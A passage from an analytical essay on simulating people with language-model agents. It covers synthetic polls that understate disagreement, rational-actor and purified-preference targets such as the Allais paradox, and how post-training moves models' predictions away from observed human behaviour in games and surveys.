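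Wu and colleagues concentrate on the two cases with low variance because they find low variance in current models. If the mean is right, they think researchers can still draw qualitative conclusions about the group, for example that fewer people drive when the charge rises. They are more cautious about exact proportions, and warn against reading meaning into the decisions of individual agents. If the mean is also wrong, researchers may learn little about the human population from the simulation. The South Korean personas in Jang and colleagues' study had both problems when asked about flexible work, giving nearly unanimous answers while the real public was divided.

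Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading AI conferences and highly cited papers, to see how often researchers make these checks. Fourteen of the studies compared their agents with some evidence about people. All fourteen checked the mean; seven found that it matched, five had mixed results and two found that it was wrong. Only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found that the agents varied less than people. No study explicitly claimed to have matched the human variance.

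Wu and colleagues also judged how much variety each research question required. Nine studies asked questions that depended heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise or when a trend reaches a tipping point. Only four of the nine checked both the mean and the variance. However, most of the studies drew modest conclusions, with 18 of the 21 claiming only qualitative, group-level patterns. A review of 21 prominent papers can't establish how common these problems are across the field, and the models in it are now old. But the newer tests by pollsters found some of the same problems.

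### What happened when pollsters tested simulated respondents

In a test the Pew Research Center published on 30 September 2026, Smith and colleagues examined whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. They gave different language models profiles of survey respondents and compared the results. They looked at ordinary opinion questions, topical questions, factual knowledge and how certain the simulated respondents were.

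Besides being inaccurate overall, Pew's digital twins combined near-unanimous answers with exaggerated differences between groups, as Smith and colleagues reported. It may seem odd that agents can differ too little and too much in the same survey. They can, because the variance of a whole sample has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance between group means}.$$

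Suppose a public consists of two equal-sized groups, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other support a policy. In a simulation of this public, everyone in the first group supports it and nobody in the second does. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the public and the simulation compare as follows.

| | Overall support | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
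|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Simulated agents | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simulation has the right mean and total variance, but it turns a mild difference between the groups into complete opposition. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance adds no information beyond the overall percentage, because it is always $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ says yes. The check that Wu and colleagues recommend therefore has to include the variance within groups, at least for this kind of question.

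The Pew Research Center summarises other research similarly, reporting that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. Estimates can be worse for groups defined by two characteristics. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for anyone who hopes simulation will replace interviews with hard-to-reach people.

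In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight tested simulated voters on 14 competitive races in the American midterms of November 2026. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed statistical description of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 results and recent surveys of party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each side. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have read the results.

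| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. About half of the gap between the two methods comes from the simulated voters' stronger Republican lean. Without each method's average lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The comparison covers only 14 races, and the methods differed by one correctly predicted winner, so it is modest evidence that the polls were better. It does not show that simulated voters are useless for forecasting. The simulation also depended on data from real people, since it used real elections and surveys to decide which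 personas to create.

Verasight found that its simulated voters mostly differed by demographic group in the right direction but by too little, whereas those in the Pew study differed by too much. How the answers were collected may explain some of this discrepancy. If the researcher uses probabilities, a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic counts as 0.6 of a Democratic vote. If the researcher asks for a single answer, the same persona may answer "Democratic" every time, so a group that only leans Democratic can appear unanimous. The two studies also used different questions. The idea of an average persona therefore only partly describes the problem, because models can understate differences between groups in one study and exaggerate them in another.

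Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that simulated answers were off by 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled each group towards an even split, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the total. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error of a 50% result from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Adding agents reduces the random error of a small sample, but it cannot correct a model that is wrong about the population.

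### Why an operator might still choose typical humans

The main argument for this target is that an operator can check whether the agents meet it. People vote, shop, answer surveys and take part in experiments, and the operator can compare the agents with the records this leaves. Verasight could find out within weeks that its simulated electorate leaned too far towards the Republicans. An operator cannot check agents with a normative target in this way.

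Some of these checks have gone well. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They described hypothetical respondents to GPT-4 and asked how these people would react to the messages and questions in each experiment. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results. The correlation would stay the same if every predicted effect were doubled, so it is good evidence that the model can tell which messages will have more effect than others, but weaker evidence that it can predict how much opinion will move.

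Simulated agents are hard to check against human answers because they are useful for questions that nobody has asked people, and they may be least reliable on those questions. In Verasight's tests, a simulation system called THESEUS came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting intention in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. An operator can only partly address this by testing the agents on questions that resemble the new one and are equally unfamiliar to the model, since accuracy on well-known questions doesn't show that the agents will be accurate on unfamiliar ones.

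Consistent simulation results cannot replace human data, because a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it reliably. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples for comparison. The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's answers.

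In other cases the results are not even consistent. Kennedy and colleagues changed only the order in which they gave a model facts about the respondents, and some estimates of overall opinion moved by ten percentage points or more. An operator who has validated one prompt should therefore test the agents again after rewriting it.

A different criticism is that typical humans are a poor model to copy. People misread prices, forget appointments, believe rumours and discriminate against each other, and agents that match them will do the same. Critics question why anyone would deliberately build such agents when better-behaved ones are available.

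A forecast needs to include these faults because they are part of what will happen. A city might want to know how often landlords would turn away applicants with foreign names if it stopped enforcing its discrimination law. Simulated landlords without prejudice would treat all applicants equally, and the city may conclude that it doesn't need the law. Ordinary mistakes matter too. If a tenth of drivers will misunderstand when the congestion charge applies, the transport office needs to know so it can plan for complaints and unpaid fines. Wu and colleagues argue that training a model to be less biased or more rational can make it less useful for research on how biases shape society. They add that people's survey answers change with the wording of a question in ways that models may fail to reproduce.

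I think we should accept this reply for descriptive use, but it justifies reproducing only the errors and prejudices that real people have, and only to the extent that they have them. Exaggerated differences between groups, like those in the Pew study, make a forecast worse. The reply also doesn't justify choosing tenants with agents built to predict how landlords behave, because the agents' prejudice would then harm actual applicants.

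It can also be hard to find out how prejudiced people are, since they may hide it when a researcher asks. Agents calibrated to landlords' survey answers would then reproduce only the prejudice that landlords admit to. For the city's question, better data would come from field experiments in which researchers send landlords pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

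## Idealised rational actors

Agents that share people's faults are useful for predicting traffic. But the transport office may want agents without those faults when it looks for loopholes in its charging rules or advises residents on the cheapest way to travel. For these tasks, an economist would suggest the rational actor, which has consistent preferences.

To be consistent, an actor must be able to compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Its preferences must stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options on a screen.

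People can break these conditions by following a sensible rule. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives the example of someone who compares flats two at a time and prefers the one that is better in more respects.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Medium | Short |
| B | Medium | Short | Long |
| C | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose someone choosing between three flats prefers B to A for its size and commute, C to B for its size and closeness to nature, and A to C for its commute and closeness to nature. An estate agent who charges a fee for every change of mind could keep collecting fees, because this person always prefers another flat to the one they have chosen. Thoma considers such sure losses the most persuasive reason to be consistent. But people can avoid these losses without having consistent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden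 (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of someone who never exchanges anything. This person can't lose money through a series of trades, but what they end up with depends only on what they started with.

### Expected utility and equilibrium

Most choices have uncertain results. The standard theory represents the actor's preferences by a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome. If a lottery $L$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

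$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

and the actor picks the lottery for which this sum is largest.

For example, two actors can each choose between 50 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 120 dollars or nothing with equal probability. The first actor's utility equals the number of dollars, so the certain payment has a utility of 50 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 120 = 60. This actor gambles. The second actor's utility is the square root of the number of dollars, so the certain payment has a utility of about 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 5.48. This actor takes the 50 dollars. Both actors are rational and differ only in their preferences.

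When the result also depends on other people, the actor needs some expectation of what they will do. Game theorists often assume a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. If $s_i^*$ is player $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ are the strategies of all the others, then

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i .$$

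In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, because at any higher average somebody would gain by guessing lower. But a rational player who faces ordinary people should guess higher than 0. If a large group's average guess is 36, the winning number is 24. An operator who asks for a rational player therefore has to specify whether the player expects the others to be rational too.

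### What a rational actor is good for

Rational actors can serve as a benchmark for measuring human error. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to choose the cheapest. A simulated consumer who always finds the lowest bill would show how much these mistakes cost.

The benchmark is less informative when the options have no obvious ranking. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and different amounts of money, while others were given the mug and then named the price at which they would sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although both groups could leave with the same things. A rational actor would give the same value in both situations, but we can't infer from this whether the students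 valued the mug too little as choosers or too much as sellers.

Rational actors can also reveal loopholes in a rule. Suppose the city exempts delivery vehicles from its congestion charge, and anyone can register a car as a delivery vehicle for a small fee. Few residents may think of this in the first month, so agents calibrated to their behaviour would predict healthy revenues. An agent that searches for the cheapest legal way to drive into the centre might register immediately, revealing a loophole that residents will eventually learn about from each other. If the agent finds no loophole, that is weaker evidence that none exists, because a cleverer driver might still find one.

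The third use is advice. Someone who asks an agent to pick an energy tariff wants the cheapest suitable one, even if they would have picked a worse one themselves, so the agent should not reproduce their mistakes.

### What rationality leaves open

In all these uses, the operator still has to supply the goals. The agent that exploits the delivery exemption has the goal of saving money. A resident who cares more about clean air could rationally pay the charge, just as Horton and colleagues' agents chose differently when given different goals. The theory also doesn't determine how much risk to accept, as the two lotteries show.

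Standards of rationality can also conflict. An unlimited optimiser compares every energy tariff at no cost and picks the cheapest. Now suppose that tariffs are equally likely to cost any amount between 900 and 1,100 dollars a year, and that checking one more takes time worth 10 dollars. If the best tariff so far costs $c$ dollars, the expected saving from one more check is

$$\int_{900}^{c} \frac{c-x}{200}\,dx = \frac{(c-900)^2}{400}.$$

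This equals 10 dollars when $c$ is about 963, so a consumer with limited time should accept any tariff below that price and stop searching. Settling for 950 dollars is a mistake only by the unlimited standard. The calculation still assumes that the consumer knows the range of prices and can work out the rule without effort. A more realistic standard would count the effort of deciding how long to search.

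Even complete agreement on goals and reasoning may leave several possible outcomes. For example, two neighbours can each drive to work alone or wait for the other to share a car. The table gives the first neighbour's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second neighbour shares | Second neighbour drives alone |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour shares | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| First neighbour drives alone | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

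Two neighbours should share a car if each expects the other to share, and drive alone if each expects the other to drive alone. There is also an equilibrium in which each shares with probability one half. A city with a thousand such pairs could have a thousand cars on the road or two thousand, with everyone behaving rationally in both cases. To predict the traffic, the transport office needs to know what the neighbours expect, which it could perhaps infer from their past behaviour.

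The ultimatum game has the same problem. If the responder plans to refuse anything below $40 out of $100 and the proposer offers $40, neither can gain by changing only their own plan. The textbook prediction of a tiny offer depends on a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires the responder's plan to be best after every possible offer, including those the proposer never makes. This rules out a self-interested responder's threat to refuse a small offer.

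### Taking the goals from the person

An operator might hope to avoid inventing goals by taking them from a real person and removing the person's mistakes. Behavioural economists have developed this idea as preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as errors, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those errors, and uses those preferences to judge what is good for the person. In the version that Infante and colleagues attribute to Thaler and Sunstein, errors come from limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.

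Purifying preferences is attractive because it keeps the person's own judgement as the standard. Someone who does this claims only to help people get what they already want, whereas a parent who limits a small child's chocolate overrules what the child really wants.

Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell whose faults sometimes prevent the person from acting on them. They object that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent. The mental processes that produce consistent choices need explaining just as much as those that produce inconsistent ones, and there is no reason to expect that removing some of these processes would leave a complete set of preferences.

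Their main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and access to all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he violates no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do, even though he makes no errors.

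A defender could require SuperReasoner to form a fixed preference anyway, but SuperReasoner might have to pick it arbitrarily, and the result would tell us little about what Joe wants.

### The Allais paradox

The Allais paradox shows the difficulty more precisely. In Leonard Savage's version, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize in dollars.

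| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chance of winning is small in both and Gamble 4's prize is much larger.

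No utility function allows both preferences. If we set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and write $u(0.5)$ and $u(2.5)$ for the utilities of the two prizes in millions, then

$$EU(1) - EU(2) = 0.11\,u(0.5) - 0.10\,u(2.5) = EU(3) - EU(4).$$

Within each pair, the gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under expected utility theory, those tickets are irrelevant to the choice. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

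The person can repair the inconsistency in two ways. They could become more cautious by keeping Gamble 1 and switching from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which is consistent if $u(0.5)$ is more than 10/11 of $u(2.5)$. Or they could become less cautious by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which is consistent if $u(0.5)$ is less than that. The theory permits both, and Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which attitude to risk is truly the person's own.

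Savage had the paradoxical preferences himself and felt obliged to change one of them. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain 500,000 dollars for a 10-in-11 chance of 2.5 million, found that he would not, and switched to Gamble 3, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this reflection, but they doubt that it leads to the only correct answer. Savage trusted his reaction to this third question more than his reactions to the first two. Someone who trusted their preference for Gamble 4 more would have kept it and changed the other preference.

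Choices that violate expected utility theory may not need repair, since some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, reject the theory as the correct account of rational choice. An operator who asks for an ideal agent would have to take a side in that dispute before the agent could answer.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method that does give a single answer. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to earlier questions about health risks. They describe the patient as replacing each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$. The Allais pattern can arise when

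$$w(1) - w(0.99) > w(0.11) - w(0.10),$$

so that losing the last percentage point of certainty matters more than falling from 11% to 10%. The doctor estimates the patient's utilities from this model, puts the real probabilities back in place of the weights, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Infante and colleagues question whether this corrects an error. A person who has just read that a probability is 1% will say it is 1%. The unequal weights are an error only if the person was trying to calculate expected utilities and got the probabilities wrong, an implausible account of how people choose between gambles.

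Infante and colleagues accept the method as a way of tidying data. A doctor has to decide somehow, and Bleichrodt and colleagues call their own assumptions controversial. Infante and colleagues compare the method to an economic model in which every job seeker has one home. An economist using the model has to assign a single address to someone who lives in two places, but this does not show where that person truly lives. Similarly, a simulated patient built by this method would reflect the operator's theory of risk as well as the patient's wishes.

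### Purification without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a cautious form of purification, denies that it requires an inner rational agent. He describes someone who generally cares about health and appearance and deeply regrets occasional sugar binges. We can infer from these concerns alone that this person would prefer fruit to cake if they were free of such lapses.

The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds some detail to Joe's case. Joe values health, but also small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might also have regretted settling for fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

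Hausman also suggests observing people's choices in a setting free of bias. Infante and colleagues reply that decades of experiments have failed to identify such a setting. For some pairs of options, people choose one when they compare them directly but put a higher price on the other when they value them separately, and neither method is obviously biased. Hausman's inference seems reasonable when nearly everything a person says and does suggests the same preference, but it gives an operator no general method for other cases.

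A later defence of purified preferences relies on structural rationality, which is a matter of whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they arose. Someone's attitudes do not fit together if, for example, they intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires choosing the fruit and still intend to choose the cake. On this account, purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ as little as possible from the real ones. This does not require a hidden reasoner, since a friend could point out the mismatch. Thoma also thinks it more plausible to treat purified preferences as ones that people ought to have than as ones already inside them.

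This answers the psychological objection, but the Allais problem remains. Each repair changes one preference, and neither is clearly closer to the original person. Thoma calls the underlying mistake the precision fallacy. Even if people ought to have precise preferences, there may be no precise fact about what those preferences would be. Analysts may then substitute their own values. Thoma notes that supporters of "nudging" tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option, and that the method for the unconscious patient favours neutrality towards risk.

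Thoma sees two honest responses. One is to leave some comparisons undecided. In an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, an analyst sets aside clear mistakes, such as choices based on false beliefs, and ranks two options only when the person's remaining choices between them agree across contexts. An operator could do something similar by simulating every acceptable repair and reporting only the conclusions common to all of them. The other is to fill the gap openly with values such as health, under democratic control, and to stop calling the result the person's own preference.

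Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, present an impossibility result that explains why no general method may be available. They identify four principles:

- Judgements about people's welfare should rest on those people's own preferences.
- People's choices do not depend on irrelevant context.
- What is good for people does not depend on irrelevant context.
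- People's choices show what is good for them.

If Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front, the second principle is false. The fourth then implies that which one is better for him depends on their position, which contradicts the third. Purification keeps the third principle and gives up the fourth, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find only limited justification for this when behaviour depends on context. They conclude that a general strategy for inferring people's true preferences might be impossible. Inference could still succeed in easy cases, such as the energy tariffs.

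Mindermann and Armstrong reach a related conclusion about machine learning in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a program that observes a person's behaviour and tries to separate their goals from how they plan. Someone who eats cake may want cake and plan well, or want fruit and plan badly. They prove that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is right, and that favouring the simplest one does not solve the problem. The program also needs assumptions about what counts as an error, which it cannot get from observation alone. More records of Joe's lunches would therefore help an operator predict what he eats, but could not by themselves show what he would want if he made no errors.

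### The perfectly informed self

Philosophers have had a similar debate about what makes something good for a person. Full-information accounts appeal to what you would desire if you knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. They address a problem with the simple view that something is good for you if you desire it, which is where Shemmer (2011) starts in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. For example, you might want a drug because you don't know about its long-term effects.

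But a better-informed version of you may want things that are no use to you. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a difficult problem. Peter Railton's account avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what that self would want you to want, given your actual situation. The informed labourer might love mathematics but recommend something else to the real one.

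David Sobel and Connie Rosati object that the idea of full information is incoherent. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like, and some lives require incompatible personalities. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely that they would have no stable personality from which to prefer either. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable.

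Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. A person told what her informed self wants for her may reply that this self is not really her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie even if an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. According to Shemmer, Rosati is not sure how strong this objection is. The adviser might have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that made the person look for better information.

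Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for turning its own desires into advice. Suppose it has learned to love expensive wine but knows that the real person would barely taste the difference. Presumably it should not recommend the wine, but that conclusion already relies on an idea of what is good for the person. Telling the adviser to be benevolent has the same problem, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the account was meant to define.

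Norlin thinks Rosati has not proved an ideal adviser impossible, and points to a more modest alternative, a version of the person who knows everything she is capable of knowing. That alternative is also more promising for simulations. A city that wants to know what residents would think after a weekend studying the congestion charge can specify the materials and keep the residents' other traits fixed. A resident who knew everything might care about such different things that real residents would have no reason to defer to her.

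### Checking an ideal agent

No dataset records what an ideal agent did. Giving real people better information and more time helps approximate one only if the ideal is a better-informed person, and even then the participants can still make mistakes.

An operator can still test some parts of the target. The operator can ask an agent to compare flats in pairs and check for circular preferences, change the order of the options, or pose both Allais questions. In simple games, the operator can also compare the agent's choices with calculated ones, as with Horton and colleagues' agents. These tests can show that an agent is not rational by a given standard. They are useful because a language model that predicts more rational behaviour than people show may still reason badly.

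Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the agent has the right goals. An agent that always chose the option with the longest name would be consistent. One agent could choose Gambles 1 and 3 on a patient's behalf and another Gambles 2 and 4, and both would pass. If they recommended different treatments, the operator would have no record showing which treatment the patient would have chosen without error.

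## What a language model reproduces when nobody chooses

Some operators never decide whether a simulated agent should behave like real people or an ideal. The transport office might tell a language model that it is a resident, describe the congestion charge and ask what it will do. The model still gives each answer some probability, so its answers will resemble those of some people more than others. If the office reports these answers as what residents will do, it is using the model's default behaviour as its target, although nobody chose it.

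Developers largely set a model's default behaviour when they train a base model to be an assistant, usually without simulation in mind. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions shows what this training changes.

### Predicting people in games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 such pairs from 23 model families. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

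- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer, who decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to judge the messages by the seller's record.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller exchange price offers without knowing what the product is worth to the other.
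- **Repeated matrix games:** two players choose between two options ten times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, they want to coordinate but prefer different options.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then recorded the probabilities of the decision words. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. After the researchers dropped pairs that put too little probability on the decision words, or in which both models predicted badly, 235 comparisons remained, of which base models won 213.

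The result reversed when people made a single decision, either in a matrix game played once or in a choice between two lotteries.

| Setting | Human data | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
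| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, about 30 people each | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models therefore won by 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 in lotteries. These data came from different people than the repeated-game data, which might explain the reversal, but the reversal also appeared within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

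Among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the base model's correlation was typically 0.43 higher in negotiation but only 0.11 higher in repeated matrix games. The advantage was smaller among small models.

### Behaviour that people approve of

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training favours behaviour that people endorse over behaviour that they exhibit. Human raters tend to like answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but players also bluff and retaliate. In a standard form of post-training, the ideal result is

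$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the base model's probability of action $a$, $r(a)$ is the reward for it, and $\beta$ determines how closely the model has to stay to the base model. Suppose that half of all players retaliate after an opponent defects, and that a base model predicts this correctly. If forgiving the opponent earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliating and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model now expects 88% of players to forgive.

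Players have nothing to retaliate against in a first round, so approved and actual behaviour may differ less there. The reversal also counts against the simpler explanation that post-training just damages the models, because damaged models should do worse everywhere.

"Normative" behaviour here can mean either what raters approve of or equilibrium play. Shapira and colleagues show that post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games are closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28 respectively. But raters who like cooperation do not necessarily like equilibrium play, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means that both players defect. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, score defection in this game as rational, yet they found language models more inclined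 to cooperate than people were. The raters' approval could explain forgiveness in long games, while textbook examples in the training data could explain equilibrium predictions in short ones. A better test would use games in which the equilibrium move differs from the one raters approve of, and would check the model after each stage of post-training.

### How far the result reaches

Shapira and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human players' decisions, not how it plays the game itself. For a single decision the difference is small, because the probability the model gives to "accept" is also how often an agent in that position would accept if it answered in one word. Over a whole game the difference can be large, because the study always gave the model the human player's real earlier moves, whereas an agent has to continue from its own. One unusually generous offer could change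 every later round. Agents also often write messages or reason before they decide, which the study did not test.

The human players faced language models instead of other people. In three of the four kinds of game, the researchers did not tell them this and gave the opponent an ordinary name such as Alice. In the fourth kind, matrix games, participants knew they might face an artificial agent. People still made the decisions, but they might bluff or retaliate differently against each other. Both models in each pair had to predict the same decisions, so the use of model opponents limits how widely the result applies more than it explains why base models won.

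Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage either. Base models normally receive plain text, while post-trained models receive text with special markers for each speaker. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the markers. The researchers also varied the wording in bargaining and negotiation, where base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. An operator therefore can't rely on a short instruction to remove the effects of post-training.

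All the models compared had publicly available base versions. Developers of the most capable models generally do not release base versions, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the comparison on those models.

Binz and colleagues found the same direction in a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants, although the average effects were small. The gap between base and post-trained models widened across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Post-trained models give less varied answers, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because their most probable answer also matched people's choices less often than the base model's did.

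### Acting as respondents or estimating their answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant doing no better than an even split between the options. Large post-trained models clearly beat base models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after it.

But Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, and read the base models' answers from token probabilities. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same two tasks, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. In one task, the models answered as individual respondents in their own words, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other,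 the models estimated the percentages directly. The table shows results for two of the three model pairs, measured as the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

| Model | Answering as respondents | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo-3 32B, post-trained | 43% | 19% |

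The post-trained models evidently contained information about public opinion that was missing from their answers when they simulated respondents. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups to about twice their real size, while base models showed about 70% of the real differences. The base models simulated respondents more accurately, but still not well. Their error was about the same as the 27% error from an even split between the options, although their errors more often fell on a neighbouring option.

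If the transport office wants to know what share of residents support the charge, it may therefore do better to ask a post-trained model for the percentage than to have the model play a thousand residents. The percentage won't help if the office needs simulated residents who talk to each other or react to a new bus route.

The default also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after post-training, and found that post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question, and post-training made predictions worse when people disagreed more than that. This fits the average persona, but the default also omits attitudes that developers discourage. On questions measuring manipulativeness or belief in conspiracy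 theories, even the best models' predictions were often less accurate than assuming that answers were evenly split.

### Does better reasoning make agents less human?

By 2024, researchers had noticed that simulated agents tend towards textbook rationality. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) asked simulated agents to divide 100 coins in the ultimatum game. With plain instructions, almost every GPT-4 agent offered 50. When the prompt included ten decisions by real players, some agents offered 40. When the researchers added a reason to each example and asked the agents to give their own reasons, 40 became the most common offer in most settings. In both versions with examples, responders accepted nearly every offer above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less.

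The researchers concluded that stronger reasoning moves agents towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour. But the agents moved only part of the way, because a purely self-interested responder would also accept 10. The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, so the agents may have been copying the examples rather than reasoning better.

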